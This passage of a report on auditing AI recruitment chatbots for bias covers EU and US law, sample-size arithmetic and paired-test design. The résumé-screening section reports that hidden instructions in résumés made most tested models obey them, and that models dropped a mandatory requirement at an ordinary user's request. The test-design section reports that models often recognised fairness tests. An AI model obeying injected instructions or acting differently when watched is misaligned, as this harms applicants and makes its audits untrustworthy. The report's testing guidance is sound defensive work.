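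EU data protection law already requires organisations to carry out an assessment before they process personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. This includes systematic automated evaluation that leads to decisions with significant effects on people, so an employer that uses a chatbot to reject applicants would normally need an assessment. The assessment must cover the risk of discrimination, but the law does not prescribe impact ratios or paired tests.

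### Colorado, California and Illinois

Colorado came closest among US states to the EU's approach. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have required employers that used high-risk AI to run a risk-management programme and complete yearly impact assessments covering discrimination. The legislature postponed the act, then repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, applies from January 2027 and drops the impact assessments. It relies mainly on notices, with explanations and human review for people who receive an adverse decision. These measures may help an applicant challenge a rejection, but an employer can provide them without comparing the tool's results across groups.

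The employment rules of California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, do not require a bias test. But when an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. An employer that never tested has less evidence for its defence, and one that found a gap and ignored it may have created evidence against itself. The rules cover any computational process that makes or facilitates an employment decision. Their examples include software that analyses word choice or voice in an online interview, so a chatbot's prose summary is easier to bring under these rules than under New York's.

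Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit its discriminatory use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The prohibition covers AI use that "has the effect" of discriminating, so an applicant need not prove intent. The law's definition of AI includes generative AI and systems that produce content, which should cover chatbots. The law doesn't require an audit, but without one the employer might not learn about a discriminatory effect until somebody complains.

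An older Illinois law covers employers that use AI to analyse recorded video interviews. Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants about the AI, explain what characteristics it evaluates and get their consent. If the AI alone decides who advances to an in-person interview, the employer must also report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

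Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that it covers neutral practices with discriminatory effects, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. A case has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
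2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

This never required employers to test, but an employer that might have to justify a gap in court had good reason to look for one first.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department went further with the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion dated 9 June and addressed to the EEOC. It argues that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so if such a gap can make employers liable, they will protect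 themselves by adjusting decisions to get the right racial balance. According to the opinion, the government would then be pushing employers into discrimination that the Constitution prohibits the government from practising.

The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, partly out of fear of a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself unlawful discrimination.

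The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to uncover practices that probably hide intentional discrimination, and it changes all three steps accordingly. On the traditional reading, the warehouse firm would have to show that its rule against applicants who spent more than six months out of work is necessary for choosing shift supervisors, which would be difficult. On the new reading, the rule is presumed to be job-related, and the firm needs only a rational business purpose, such as a preference for recent experience. A rejected woman would have to prove that the rule itself caused the gap and identify an alternative that works equally well and costs no more, so she would probably lose.

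Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion misdescribes how disparate impact is proved and misreads the statute's text and purpose, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The three steps above support their first point, since an employer can already defend a gap by showing that the practice is job-related. *Griggs* is also a problem for the opinion, because the Court ruled against the employer even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that *Griggs* involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. The opinion's best support is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed part of the Voting Rights Act in much the same way, so the Court might do the same to Title VII.

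For now, the law that courts apply has not changed. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* states that the opinion binds only the EEOC, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers. If an employer stops checking for gaps between groups because the EEOC has lost interest, its applicants could still sue.

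Federal agencies are also withdrawing the guidance and data that employers and investigators have used. In July, the EEOC moved to end the yearly workforce demographic reports that tens of thousands of employers submit (ABC News, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). In October, it voted to rescind guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). That month it also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*), probably the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Auditors could keep using the rule if the EEOC withdrew the guidelines, but it would carry less official weight.

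### The case before the Supreme Court

On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a school admissions case that could affect this dispute. Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, say the district designed a race-neutral admissions policy to reduce the number of Asian American children in its selective middle schools. Lower courts dismissed the case because these children were still not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether the parents must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*).

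The case therefore concerns how to prove intent under the Constitution, and the Court could decide it without ruling on Title VII. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* says the case could still affect employment. The most direct effect might be on what employers do after an audit. If the parents win, it could become easier to argue that changing a neutral rule to alter the racial balance is itself discrimination, even if the group disadvantaged by the change still does well overall. An employer that dropped its career-gap rule after finding a racial disparity would then want to show that the rule was also a poor way to choose supervisors.

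Under current law, an employer takes less legal risk by changing a hiring tool before launch than by discarding its results afterwards. In *Ricci*, the Court objected to New Haven discarding results that candidates had already earned, but it said that employers may consider, before they use a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity.

### What would survive a narrower doctrine

Disparate treatment would remain unlawful. An applicant whose name lowered her score could still sue, though she may struggle to show that the firm intended the difference. Statistics would help her, since even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts them as evidence of intent.

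Disabled applicants' claims rest on a separate statute, the Americans with Disabilities Act, which prohibits selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are job-related and necessary. It also requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, such as letting a deaf applicant type her answers to a voice chatbot. Age claims rest on another statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left aside. One question in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate impact claims under that statute.

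State law is harder to predict. If the Supreme Court narrowed disparate impact by reinterpreting Title VII, the Illinois law and California's rules would stay as they are. If it held that the Constitution forbids liability for unintended racial effects, those laws could be challenged, because the guarantee of equal protection also binds the states. New York City's audit requirement would be less open to challenge, since it makes employers publish a ratio but does not penalize them for a low one. An employer that recruits in Europe would have to comply with the EU's rules on indirect discrimination whatever the American courts decide.

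## Why test before launch, and the objections

Outside New York City and, from December 2027, the EU, an employer can usually decide for itself whether to check a hiring tool for bias before using it. The case for testing first has five premises:

1. A fault in the tool recurs in interview after interview.
2. Applicants cannot see how the tool treats others, so their complaints reveal little.
3. Employers often do not know the race, sex, age or disability of people who abandon a chat.
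4. An applicant who wrongly loses a job can rarely get it back.
5. A test before launch can find some of these faults at an acceptable cost.

Critics mostly dispute the last premise, though some argue that the delay itself does harm.

### Repeated faults and biased recruiters

A recruiter who thinks that people with foreign accents make poor supervisors harms only the applicants she screens, and her colleagues may disagree with her. If the warehouse firm's chatbot misrecognizes speech in those accents, it will do so at every site and at every hour. Applicants can run into the same fault at other employers, who may use the same model. A single repair helps everyone, but somebody has to find the fault first.

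But human recruiters also discriminate, so delaying a tool to test it may keep a worse process in place. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites a field experiment in which Black graduates of elite universities such as Harvard got only as many callbacks as white graduates of much less selective ones. Human discretion can also make hiring less accurate. Zhao and Wei cite a study of 15 service firms in which more frequent exceptions to a job test's recommendations were associated with worse hires on average. In the Philippine field experiment, applicants got more job offers after an AI interview than after one with a recruiter.

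These findings are good reasons not to treat recruiters as a safe default, but they do not show that a particular untested chatbot is better than a particular employer's recruiters. The employer can find that out only by measuring both. Whether the delay prevents more harm than it causes depends on the size of each gap, as the worked example below shows.

### What complaints and live data miss

An applicant who hears only that the shifts are demanding cannot know that others also heard about fixed shifts, so she is unlikely to complain. But an employer can monitor a tool without waiting for complaints by comparing the pass rates of real applicants, who have real accents and have had careers that no tester would think to invent.

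Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after launch, as users change and people find new uses for the system. They want auditors to estimate continuously how likely a system is to be breaking a set limit, such as one on unfairness.

Zhao and Wei describe an audit of live data, about 497,000 records from a public employment agency. Men and women did about equally well overall, but there were gaps by age, by salary level and between groups defined by more than one characteristic. A test with a few hundred invented applicants could easily have missed some of these gaps. But the auditors could not fully establish the cause, because the records did not include applicants' qualifications or employers' later decisions and the vendor disclosed little about its software.

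Live data are least informative about applicants who quit before finishing. Suppose 100 native and 100 non-native speakers of English start the warehouse firm's voice interview. All the native speakers finish, and 50 pass. The chatbot mishears the non-native speakers so often that 40 of them give up, and 30 of the remaining 60 pass. Among people who finished, both groups have a pass rate of 50%. Among people who started, the rate is 50% for native speakers and 30% for non-native speakers, an impact ratio of 0.60.

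The firm can calculate the second figure only if it knows which group each applicant who left the chat belonged to. It could ask everyone at the start, but many people decline to answer. Only about 40% of pymetrics's applicants reported their race. In a test with simulated applicants, the tester knows each one's group and qualifications and can see where every conversation ended.

### Three ways to introduce the same chatbot

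Suppose the warehouse firm has 20,000 applicants a year, half Black and half white, and the two groups are equally qualified. Because of a fault, its chatbot passes 30% of the white applicants and 27% of the Black ones. The impact ratio is 0.90, so the four-fifths rule would not flag the gap.

The firm wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The standard formula for comparing two pass rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number of applicants it needs in each group:

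*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.197) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 3,550.

The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. The firm therefore needs about 7,100 applicants, or a little over four months of applications.

If the firm launches the chatbot and monitors it, all 7,100 applicants go through the faulty tool first. About 107 Black applicants (3% of 3,550) fail because of the fault.

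Before launch, the firm can test the chatbot on pairs of simulated applicants who differ only in signals of race. The number of pairs it needs depends on how often the two applicants in a pair get different decisions. In the callback test described earlier, this happened in about 12% of GPT-oss-120b's pairs. At that rate, the firm needs 7.85 × 0.12 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,050 pairs, and no real applicants. But the test will miss a fault that involves something the pairs do not vary, and the firm will then be no better off than if it had launched without testing.

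In a trial alongside human screening, real applicants talk to the chatbot, but recruiters screen all of them too and decide without seeing its verdicts. The firm still needs 7,100 applicants to measure the chatbot's gap. Comparing the chatbot's verdicts with the recruiters' on the same people requires only about 3,500 applicants if the two disagree about one in ten. That comparison measures the difference between the chatbot's gap and the recruiters' gap, but not the size of either.

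| Option | Simulated interviews | Real applicants who meet the chatbot before the firm finds the gap | Of these, how many the chatbot can reject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch and monitor | 0 | 7,100 | 7,100 |
| Test, then launch: the test finds the gap | 2,100 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then launch: the test misses the gap | 2,100 | 7,100 | 7,100 |
| Trial beside recruiters | 0 | 3,500 to 7,100 | 0 |

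These figures are likely to understate how much live data a firm would need, because they assume that every applicant states their race and that the firm checks only once, for one gap in one kind of job. If only 40% stated their race, the firm would need about 17,750 applicants, which would take almost 11 months. If everyone stated their race but only 15% of applicants were Black, it would need about 13,600.

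A small trial can also miss bias, even if it is realistic. With 2,000 applicants, the firm would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the 3-point gap. The trial could still reveal crashes, refusals and misheard answers within days.

The same numbers help to weigh the harm from delay. Suppose testing takes six weeks, during which recruiters screen about 2,300 applicants. If the recruiters have a 2-point gap, the average Kline, Rose and Walters found, about 23 Black applicants lose out. If the firm had launched the faulty chatbot instead, 107 would have lost out. Assuming the firm would repair any fault it found, testing prevents more harm than it causes when the chance that the chatbot has such a fault and the test finds it is above 23 ÷ 107, or roughly one in five. With a 5-point gap among the recruiters, that chance would have to be above one in two. An employer with badly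 biased recruiters may therefore do better with a quick test than a thorough one.

If the firm finds the gap only after launch, the chatbot has already rejected about 2,590 Black applicants, and the statistics cannot show which 107 of them should have passed. The firm could ask all of them to apply again, but it has filled many of the jobs. If the tool had ranked résumés, the firm could repair it and rerun the old applications, but a chatbot's transcripts do not contain answers to questions it never asked. The firm may also have no address for people who gave up before applying.

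### What a test can predict

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) show in *Can AI Judge You?* that an employer can test a résumé screener without real applicants. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs, controlling the qualifications in each, and gave them to four LLMs. They found little or no bias based on names, even with Indian surnames associated with caste.

They did find faults that comparing pass rates would probably not reveal. When a model compared two résumés, their order affected which one it chose. When a candidate hid an instruction to the software in the résumé, three of the four models often obeyed it. Clearly separating the résumé from the employer's instructions cut the rate at which they obeyed from about 96% to under 6% in the best case. Until the prompt set out who was allowed to drop a mandatory requirement, the models also complied 65% of the time when an ordinary user asked them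 to drop one for a single candidate, which a recruiter could use to favour a friend.

Some useful checks are simple. Zhao and Wei describe an audit of two commercial tools that claim to predict personality. The tools' results changed materially when the testers altered details such as the file format. An employer could run the same check on a few of its own files.

Paired tests can also give clearer answers than real applications. In the study of Texas teaching applicants, the paired test detected small gaps, while the impact ratios were too imprecise to support strong conclusions, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal.

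A tool that does well in a laboratory may not do well with real applicants, who interrupt, misunderstand questions and switch languages. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic résumés covered a limited range of careers and formats, and that they did not study how recruiters would use the results. A tool can also pass a bias test because it is bad at assessing applicants. For example, a tool that gave every applicant 70 points would have no gap between groups. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, several of the eight tools that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience.

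An employer learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. If the chatbot repeatedly mistranscribes recordings of certain accents, it will probably mistranscribe real applicants with those accents too. If it transcribes the recordings well, the employer has ruled out one fault under one set of conditions, which is enough to justify the test but does not show that the chatbot is fair.

### When the provider changes the model

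A test result can also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It covers the most capable general-purpose AI systems, but a hiring tool built on such a model has the same problem. Roy and colleagues add that a new prompt, screening rule or set of permissions can change the behaviour that the employer tested.

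Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when those change materially. An employer can keep its test conversations and rerun them after each update, which takes much less work than designing them again. This works only if the employer knows about the update. A large customer can require notice of updates in its contract, while a small one may have to rerun a few conversations every month and look for differences.

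### Who pays the auditor

An audit can do harm if it makes a bad tool look safe. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, calls this "audit washing" and mentions New York City's hiring audits as a case where an incomplete assessment can still comply with the law. The risk is greater when the auditor depends on the audited company for income. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) says that most third-party auditors of algorithms are now in this position.

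The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher.

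The researchers then tried a different system at 233 of 473 plants. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, these plants were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies rechecked some of the reports, and in the second year accurate auditors earned a bonus. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. No one has shown that auditors of hiring tools skew their results in the same way, but they have a similar incentive.

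Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest grading an auditor's independence instead of just declaring it. The lowest grade goes to people who review their own work, the next to a second team under the same management, and the one after that to a separate organisation that the audited company pays. The highest goes to an auditor whom another party appoints and pays, with an enforceable right of access. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers as possible payers, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, but say there is too little evidence to recommend any one arrangement.

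Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, argued in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that outside audits tend to come after a system has harmed people. Internal auditors can inspect training data and unfinished versions, and their findings can lead the company to abandon a product before launch. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit.

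An employer that tests a purchased chatbot is only partly independent. It didn't build the tool and has little reason to protect the provider's reputation. But the HR manager who chose the chatbot may not want to hear that it failed, so someone else at the firm should run the test.

### The cost to small employers

A test costs roughly the same however many people apply. A $20,000 test would cost the warehouse firm $1 per yearly applicant, but a firm that gets 200 applicants would pay $100 for each. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that small start-ups developing AI might give up on a product because they cannot manage even a basic audit.

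Monitoring doesn't solve this problem, because small employers also have the least live data. At 200 applicants a year, the smaller firm would need more than 35 years to reach the 7,100 applicants in the example, so it depends more on tests before launch than a large firm does. The provider can do most of this testing once for all its customers. The employer would then check its own questions, rules and settings, in perhaps a few dozen conversations. A test of that size would find a chatbot that ignores requests for a written interview, but it would not detect a 3-point gap.

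### Proposals for auditing

People who design audits disagree mostly about who should test and how often. Raji and colleagues proposed an internal audit in five stages: set the scope, map the system and the people involved, collect the documents, run the tests, and reflect on the results. In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Mökander, Schuett and colleagues preferred outside auditors and divided the work into three layers. A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, a model audit examines the model itself, and an application audit examines a product built on it.

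Mökander and colleagues argue that auditors can tell little about unjust discrimination from the model alone, because such discrimination depends on how and where people use the model. Yet they would make only governance and model audits compulsory for developers, and use application audits more selectively. That would make the application audit optional for a recruitment chatbot, even though it is the most relevant one.

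Recent proposals are more specific to hiring. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) suggests giving the model the employer's actual job advert and a balanced set of candidate profiles, once with the model as recruiter and once as job seeker, and recording every result. Practising auditors have proposed checking governance and risk as well as impact ratios, in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on audits under New York City's law. Vendors can also run the tests themselves and have an outside firm check them, as Eightfold did, but this gives the vendor considerable control over what the audit covers.

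Regulators disagree on who should do the testing. New York City chose outside auditors, while the EU relies mainly on companies to regulate themselves, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes. However, the EU's rules for high-risk systems still apply after launch. Zhao and Wei point out that both providers and employers will have to monitor a system in use.

There is much less evidence that any of this makes hiring fairer. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that more than 66% were concepts or proposals and that most lacked an independent outside auditor. Zhao and Wei found little evidence about whether fixes made after hiring audits work.

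The five premises therefore support testing before launch alongside monitoring afterwards. Mökander and colleagues also want both, as do Brundage and colleagues. Simulated applicants can reveal a fault before anyone misses out on a job because of it, while only live data can show how the tool treats people the testers did not imagine. An employer whose chatbot passes the test has reason to let it talk to real applicants, preferably with recruiters still making the decisions at first.

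## Setting the scope and testing the decisions

The first three steps of an audit need no real applicants. The tester writes down exactly what the employer plans to use and what would count as a failure, checks that the tool can distinguish stronger applicants from weaker ones, and then runs paired tests. These steps cover passes, rejections, scores and rankings, but testing what a chatbot tells people requires other methods.

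### Step one: define the system and set the limits

The tester should examine the configured system rather than the language model alone, because changing the instructions or cut-off can change how a model behaves, and the same cut-off can be stricter for one model than for another. Roy and colleagues had four models give each résumé both a score from 0 to 100 and a shortlist decision. The score that best separated a model's own acceptances from its rejections was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. If the warehouse firm's provider replaced one of these models with another and the firm kept its old cut-off, the filter could become much stricter or looser.

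Even two versions of one company's model can score résumés differently. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, the slower version of Google's Gemini scored an underqualified résumé nearly 30 points lower, on average, than the fast version.

Other settings may matter less. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage. In the hiring test, rewording the instructions did not detectably change the race gap, and neither did having the model return its decision through a software function. But a tester cannot know in advance which settings will matter for a particular tool, so the audit record should fix all of them:

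- the exact model version, and settings such as temperature and whether the model reasons before it answers;
- the full instructions, including the provider's own if the provider will disclose them;
- the job advert, the criteria and the format of the answer;
- every cut-off and fixed rule, such as rejecting anyone who cannot work nights;
- what the recruiter sees, and what happens to an applicant if the recruiter does nothing;
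- who may change a rule or waive a requirement.

Nothing an applicant writes should be able to change the rules.

The tester then lists every point where the system can pass, reject, rank or discourage someone. For the warehouse firm, the list might look like this:

| Point | How an applicant can lose out | What to compare between groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions before applying | A discouraging answer puts her off | The content and tone of the answers |
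| Question about night shifts | The tool reads "I could do some nights" as a no | Share who pass |
| Résumé score | She scores below 70 | Share who score 70 or more |
| Ranked list | The recruiter stops reading after 50 names | Share in the top 50 |
| Voice interview | The call fails, or she gives up | Share who finish |
| Interview rating | The tool does not recommend her | Share it recommends |
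| Whole process | Any of the above | Share of starters who reach a recruiter |

The last row matters because small gaps at several points can add up to a large one.

Next, the firm chooses which groups to compare. New York's combinations of race and sex are a sensible minimum, and the firm should add age and disability, which the city's audit leaves out. It should also plan to report results for each job separately, because pooled results can hide a gap between groups in one job.

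Finally, the firm sets a limit for each measure, such as a gap of no more than 3 percentage points in a paired test, and writes down what it will do if the tool exceeds it. Converting the gap into a number of applicants helps the firm choose the limit. The firm has about 10,000 Black applicants a year, so with a 3-point gap, about 300 fewer of them would pass.

All of this has to happen before anyone sees results. In the Texas teaching data, which groups came out ahead depended on the cut-off. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test before collecting data. They later added five tests, which they reported separately with their reasons for adding them. An employer can do the same by recording its decisions in a dated document that someone outside the project keeps.

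### Step two: check that the tool can judge applicants

*Fairness Is Not Enough* uses the term "Illusion of Neutrality" for a tool that shows no gap between groups only because it cannot judge applicants. The clearest example is the free version of Grok 3 in mid-2025. For two of the three test résumés, it gave the same average score under every group of names as it did with the name removed. But when scoring applicants for a human resources job, it gave 92 points to a human resources manager, 92 to a call-centre manager with a graphic design degree, and 89 to a finance manager. The fast version of ChatGPT gave them 83, 61 and 24.

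The study also included a trick résumé for a finance director job. It described a career in the service industry but used finance terms in absurd ways, such as mentioning overheard conversations about working capital. Grok gave it 92 points, but gave 15 to a résumé with a similar career and no finance terms. The slower version of Mistral's LeChat gave the two résumés 89.5 and 10. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both résumés low scores.

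These products have since changed, but the tests are easy to copy. The warehouse firm could submit applications from an experienced shift supervisor, a restaurant cook, and the same cook with "forklift", "inventory" and "dispatch" added throughout. If the cook's altered application scores close to the supervisor's, there is little point in then testing for bias.

#### Pairs with a known better candidate

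Passing that test shows only that the tool can spot an obvious mismatch. Real applicants are often much closer in their qualifications, and recruiters may disagree about who is better. To avoid that disagreement, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, took the required and preferred qualifications from a real job advert and had a model write a résumé that met exactly the required ones. They then removed one to three required qualifications, or added one to three preferred ones. The better candidate in each pair had everything the other had and something more, so no one had to weigh a degree against five years' experience.

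The researchers built pairs of résumés from 186 job adverts and showed them to nine models, which could choose either candidate or call it a tie. The table shows how often four of the models chose the better candidate. The lower and higher figures come from résumés written by two different models.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
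| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

For eight of the nine models, at least 84% of the errors were ties. A tie is a less serious error than choosing the worse candidate, but a tool that has to rank applicants must break ties, perhaps by an irrelevant factor such as the order in which the applications arrived.

The figures probably overstate the models' accuracy. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymized real résumés from an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by about 9 percentage points on average. The method also treats every qualification as equally important, although employers do not. Its main advantage is that employers can apply it to their own job adverts and concentrate on pairs of résumés that differ by one qualification, since many real applicants probably differ by about that much.

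The employer still has to check the pairs by hand. Castleman and colleagues found a few pairs where the edit had changed only the summary at the top of the résumé, and they discarded pairs that differed by fewer than 120 characters.

#### Scores, verdicts and comparisons

Roy and colleagues used the same method to compare answer formats. They used 210 résumés, with one baseline for each of 14 Indian jobs, in fields from software to medicine, and 14 edited versions of each baseline. Fifteen specialists reviewed a sample and agreed with the intended order in about 80% of their judgments, so that order was open to some dispute. Four openly available models assessed the résumés in six formats: a shortlist decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. The researchers repeated each assessment 20 times.

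The table shows the share of the 14 jobs in which the result got worse on average after the researchers removed three required qualifications.

| Model | Shortlist or reject | Rating from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

Scores separated the candidates better than shortlist decisions did. The comparison somewhat favours scores, because any drop in the average counts, even a fraction of a point. Still, in 12 of the 14 jobs, Nemotron shortlisted candidates who lacked three required qualifications as often as those who had them all. For a software job, MiniMax's average score was 72.0 for the candidate with all the qualifications and 59.5 for the version without those three, yet it shortlisted both every time.

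This suggests asking the model for a score and letting the employer set the cut-off. The four models used the scale so differently that the employer has to choose the cut-off by testing it on its own jobs.

A checklist can contain errors, though it seems safer still because a recruiter can verify each entry. All four models reliably detected preferred qualifications that the researchers had added. But when a required qualification was missing, MiniMax detected the omission only 26% of the time and DeepSeek 87%. If the warehouse firm requires supervisors to hold a forklift licence, it should delete the licence from some test résumés and check whether the tool still marks that requirement as met.

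Comparing candidates side by side worked worst. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it less than half the time when it came first. In rankings of four candidates, the strongest did best when listed last. Vohra and Ravikiran instead found a small advantage for the candidate listed first, so testers can't assume which position a tool will favor. If a tool compares applicants, testers should run each comparison in every order, which means two orders for a pair and 24 for a group of four.

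The tester should also submit some applications more than once without changing anything. *Fairness Is Not Enough* found that when Gemini's slower version scored one résumé repeatedly, the standard deviation was almost 30% of the average score. With a tool that inconsistent, applications that differ only in the name could easily receive different scores by chance, so the tester needs to know how often that happens before interpreting a paired test.

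### Step three: build the pairs

The results of a paired test depend on which signal differs within each pair. Names are the usual signal, but a name can also suggest class, region or age, and models may react to how rare it is, as in Wilson and Caliskan's test. The best protection is to use many names per group, drawn from lists that record how people perceive them, and to match the groups on how common the names are. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 full names, five for each combination of four races and two sexes, and checked that removing any one name did not change the results.

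*Fairness Is Not Enough* included résumés with no name and also asked each model to guess the sex and ethnicity behind every name. A model that doesn't infer these from names will show no gap between groups, but that doesn't show it is unbiased. The paper also warns against realistic contact details, because many of its invented Gmail addresses turned out to belong to real people. Testers should instead use the reserved domain example.com and reserved phone numbers in every version of a résumé.

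Names are also a weak signal. Castleman and colleagues gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates, so the correct answer was a tie. The models generally picked a winner more often when the résumés mentioned an award or association linked to race or sex than when only the names differed. With these explicit signals, they wrongly preferred white men in 14% of pairs and candidates from the other groups in an average of 24%. Part of that difference may be because the models reacted to how unusual it is to have an award for white men as such. A tester who uses a membership or award as a signal should look for a counterpart that is equally prestigious and plausible.

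Dates are harder to change, because moving the graduation year back to make an applicant older leaves either a longer career or an unexplained gap. The tester could give the older applicant an earlier job in an unrelated field, followed by the same ten years in warehouses as the younger one. The career change might still affect the model's output, so it is worth also testing a younger applicant who changed careers. For disability, the tester could add membership of a disabled employees' network to one version and of another staff network to the other.

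#### Avoiding false results

Small mistakes in an audit's design can create a false gap between groups. When Vohra and Ravikiran first tested reworded instructions, one version appeared to lower Black candidates' ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. This happened because the schedule that assigned names to applications had given Black names to weaker ones. Those applications averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for the applications with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points. Every base résumé therefore needs to appear under every group equally often, including in any smaller follow-up test.

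A test can also be too obvious. All five models ranked four applications equal every time when only the names differed. When asked separately what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They also ranked applicants equal when only a hobby differed, so they may have been treating otherwise identical applications the same rather than hiding a preference. Either way, the result doesn't show how they rank real applicants, who are never identical.

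Vohra and Ravikiran addressed this by mixing strong and weak applications in each group of four and rotating the names, so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place on the list. Only 2% of the models' descriptions then mentioned a fairness test. If the employer's tool reads one application at a time, the tester should submit them that way, since none of the models' descriptions of single applications mentioned a fairness test.

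#### Varying the job advert

Most paired tests change the applicant and keep the job the same. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, also changed the job advert in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They asked six models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Of the 40 adverts in the test for sex bias, half used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive".

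Women averaged 6.72 for the competitive adverts, slightly below men's 6.85, and 7.53 for the collaborative ones, above men's 7.11. The difference between the two kinds of advert was statistically significant for women but not for men, and the pattern persisted when the researchers hid the job titles.

For race, the researchers wrote 20 pairs of adverts with the same job title. One advert in each pair welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style.

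| Stated race or ethnicity | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Black or African American | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |

On average across the models, white candidates scored lowest with both kinds of advert. Scores for the other groups dropped more when the advert stressed cultural fit, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe as a penalty for candidates who are not white. But the "cultural fit" wording mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive wording had given those groups. Mistral's model was the exception, scoring the other groups 1.27 points below white candidates when the advert stressed cultural fit.

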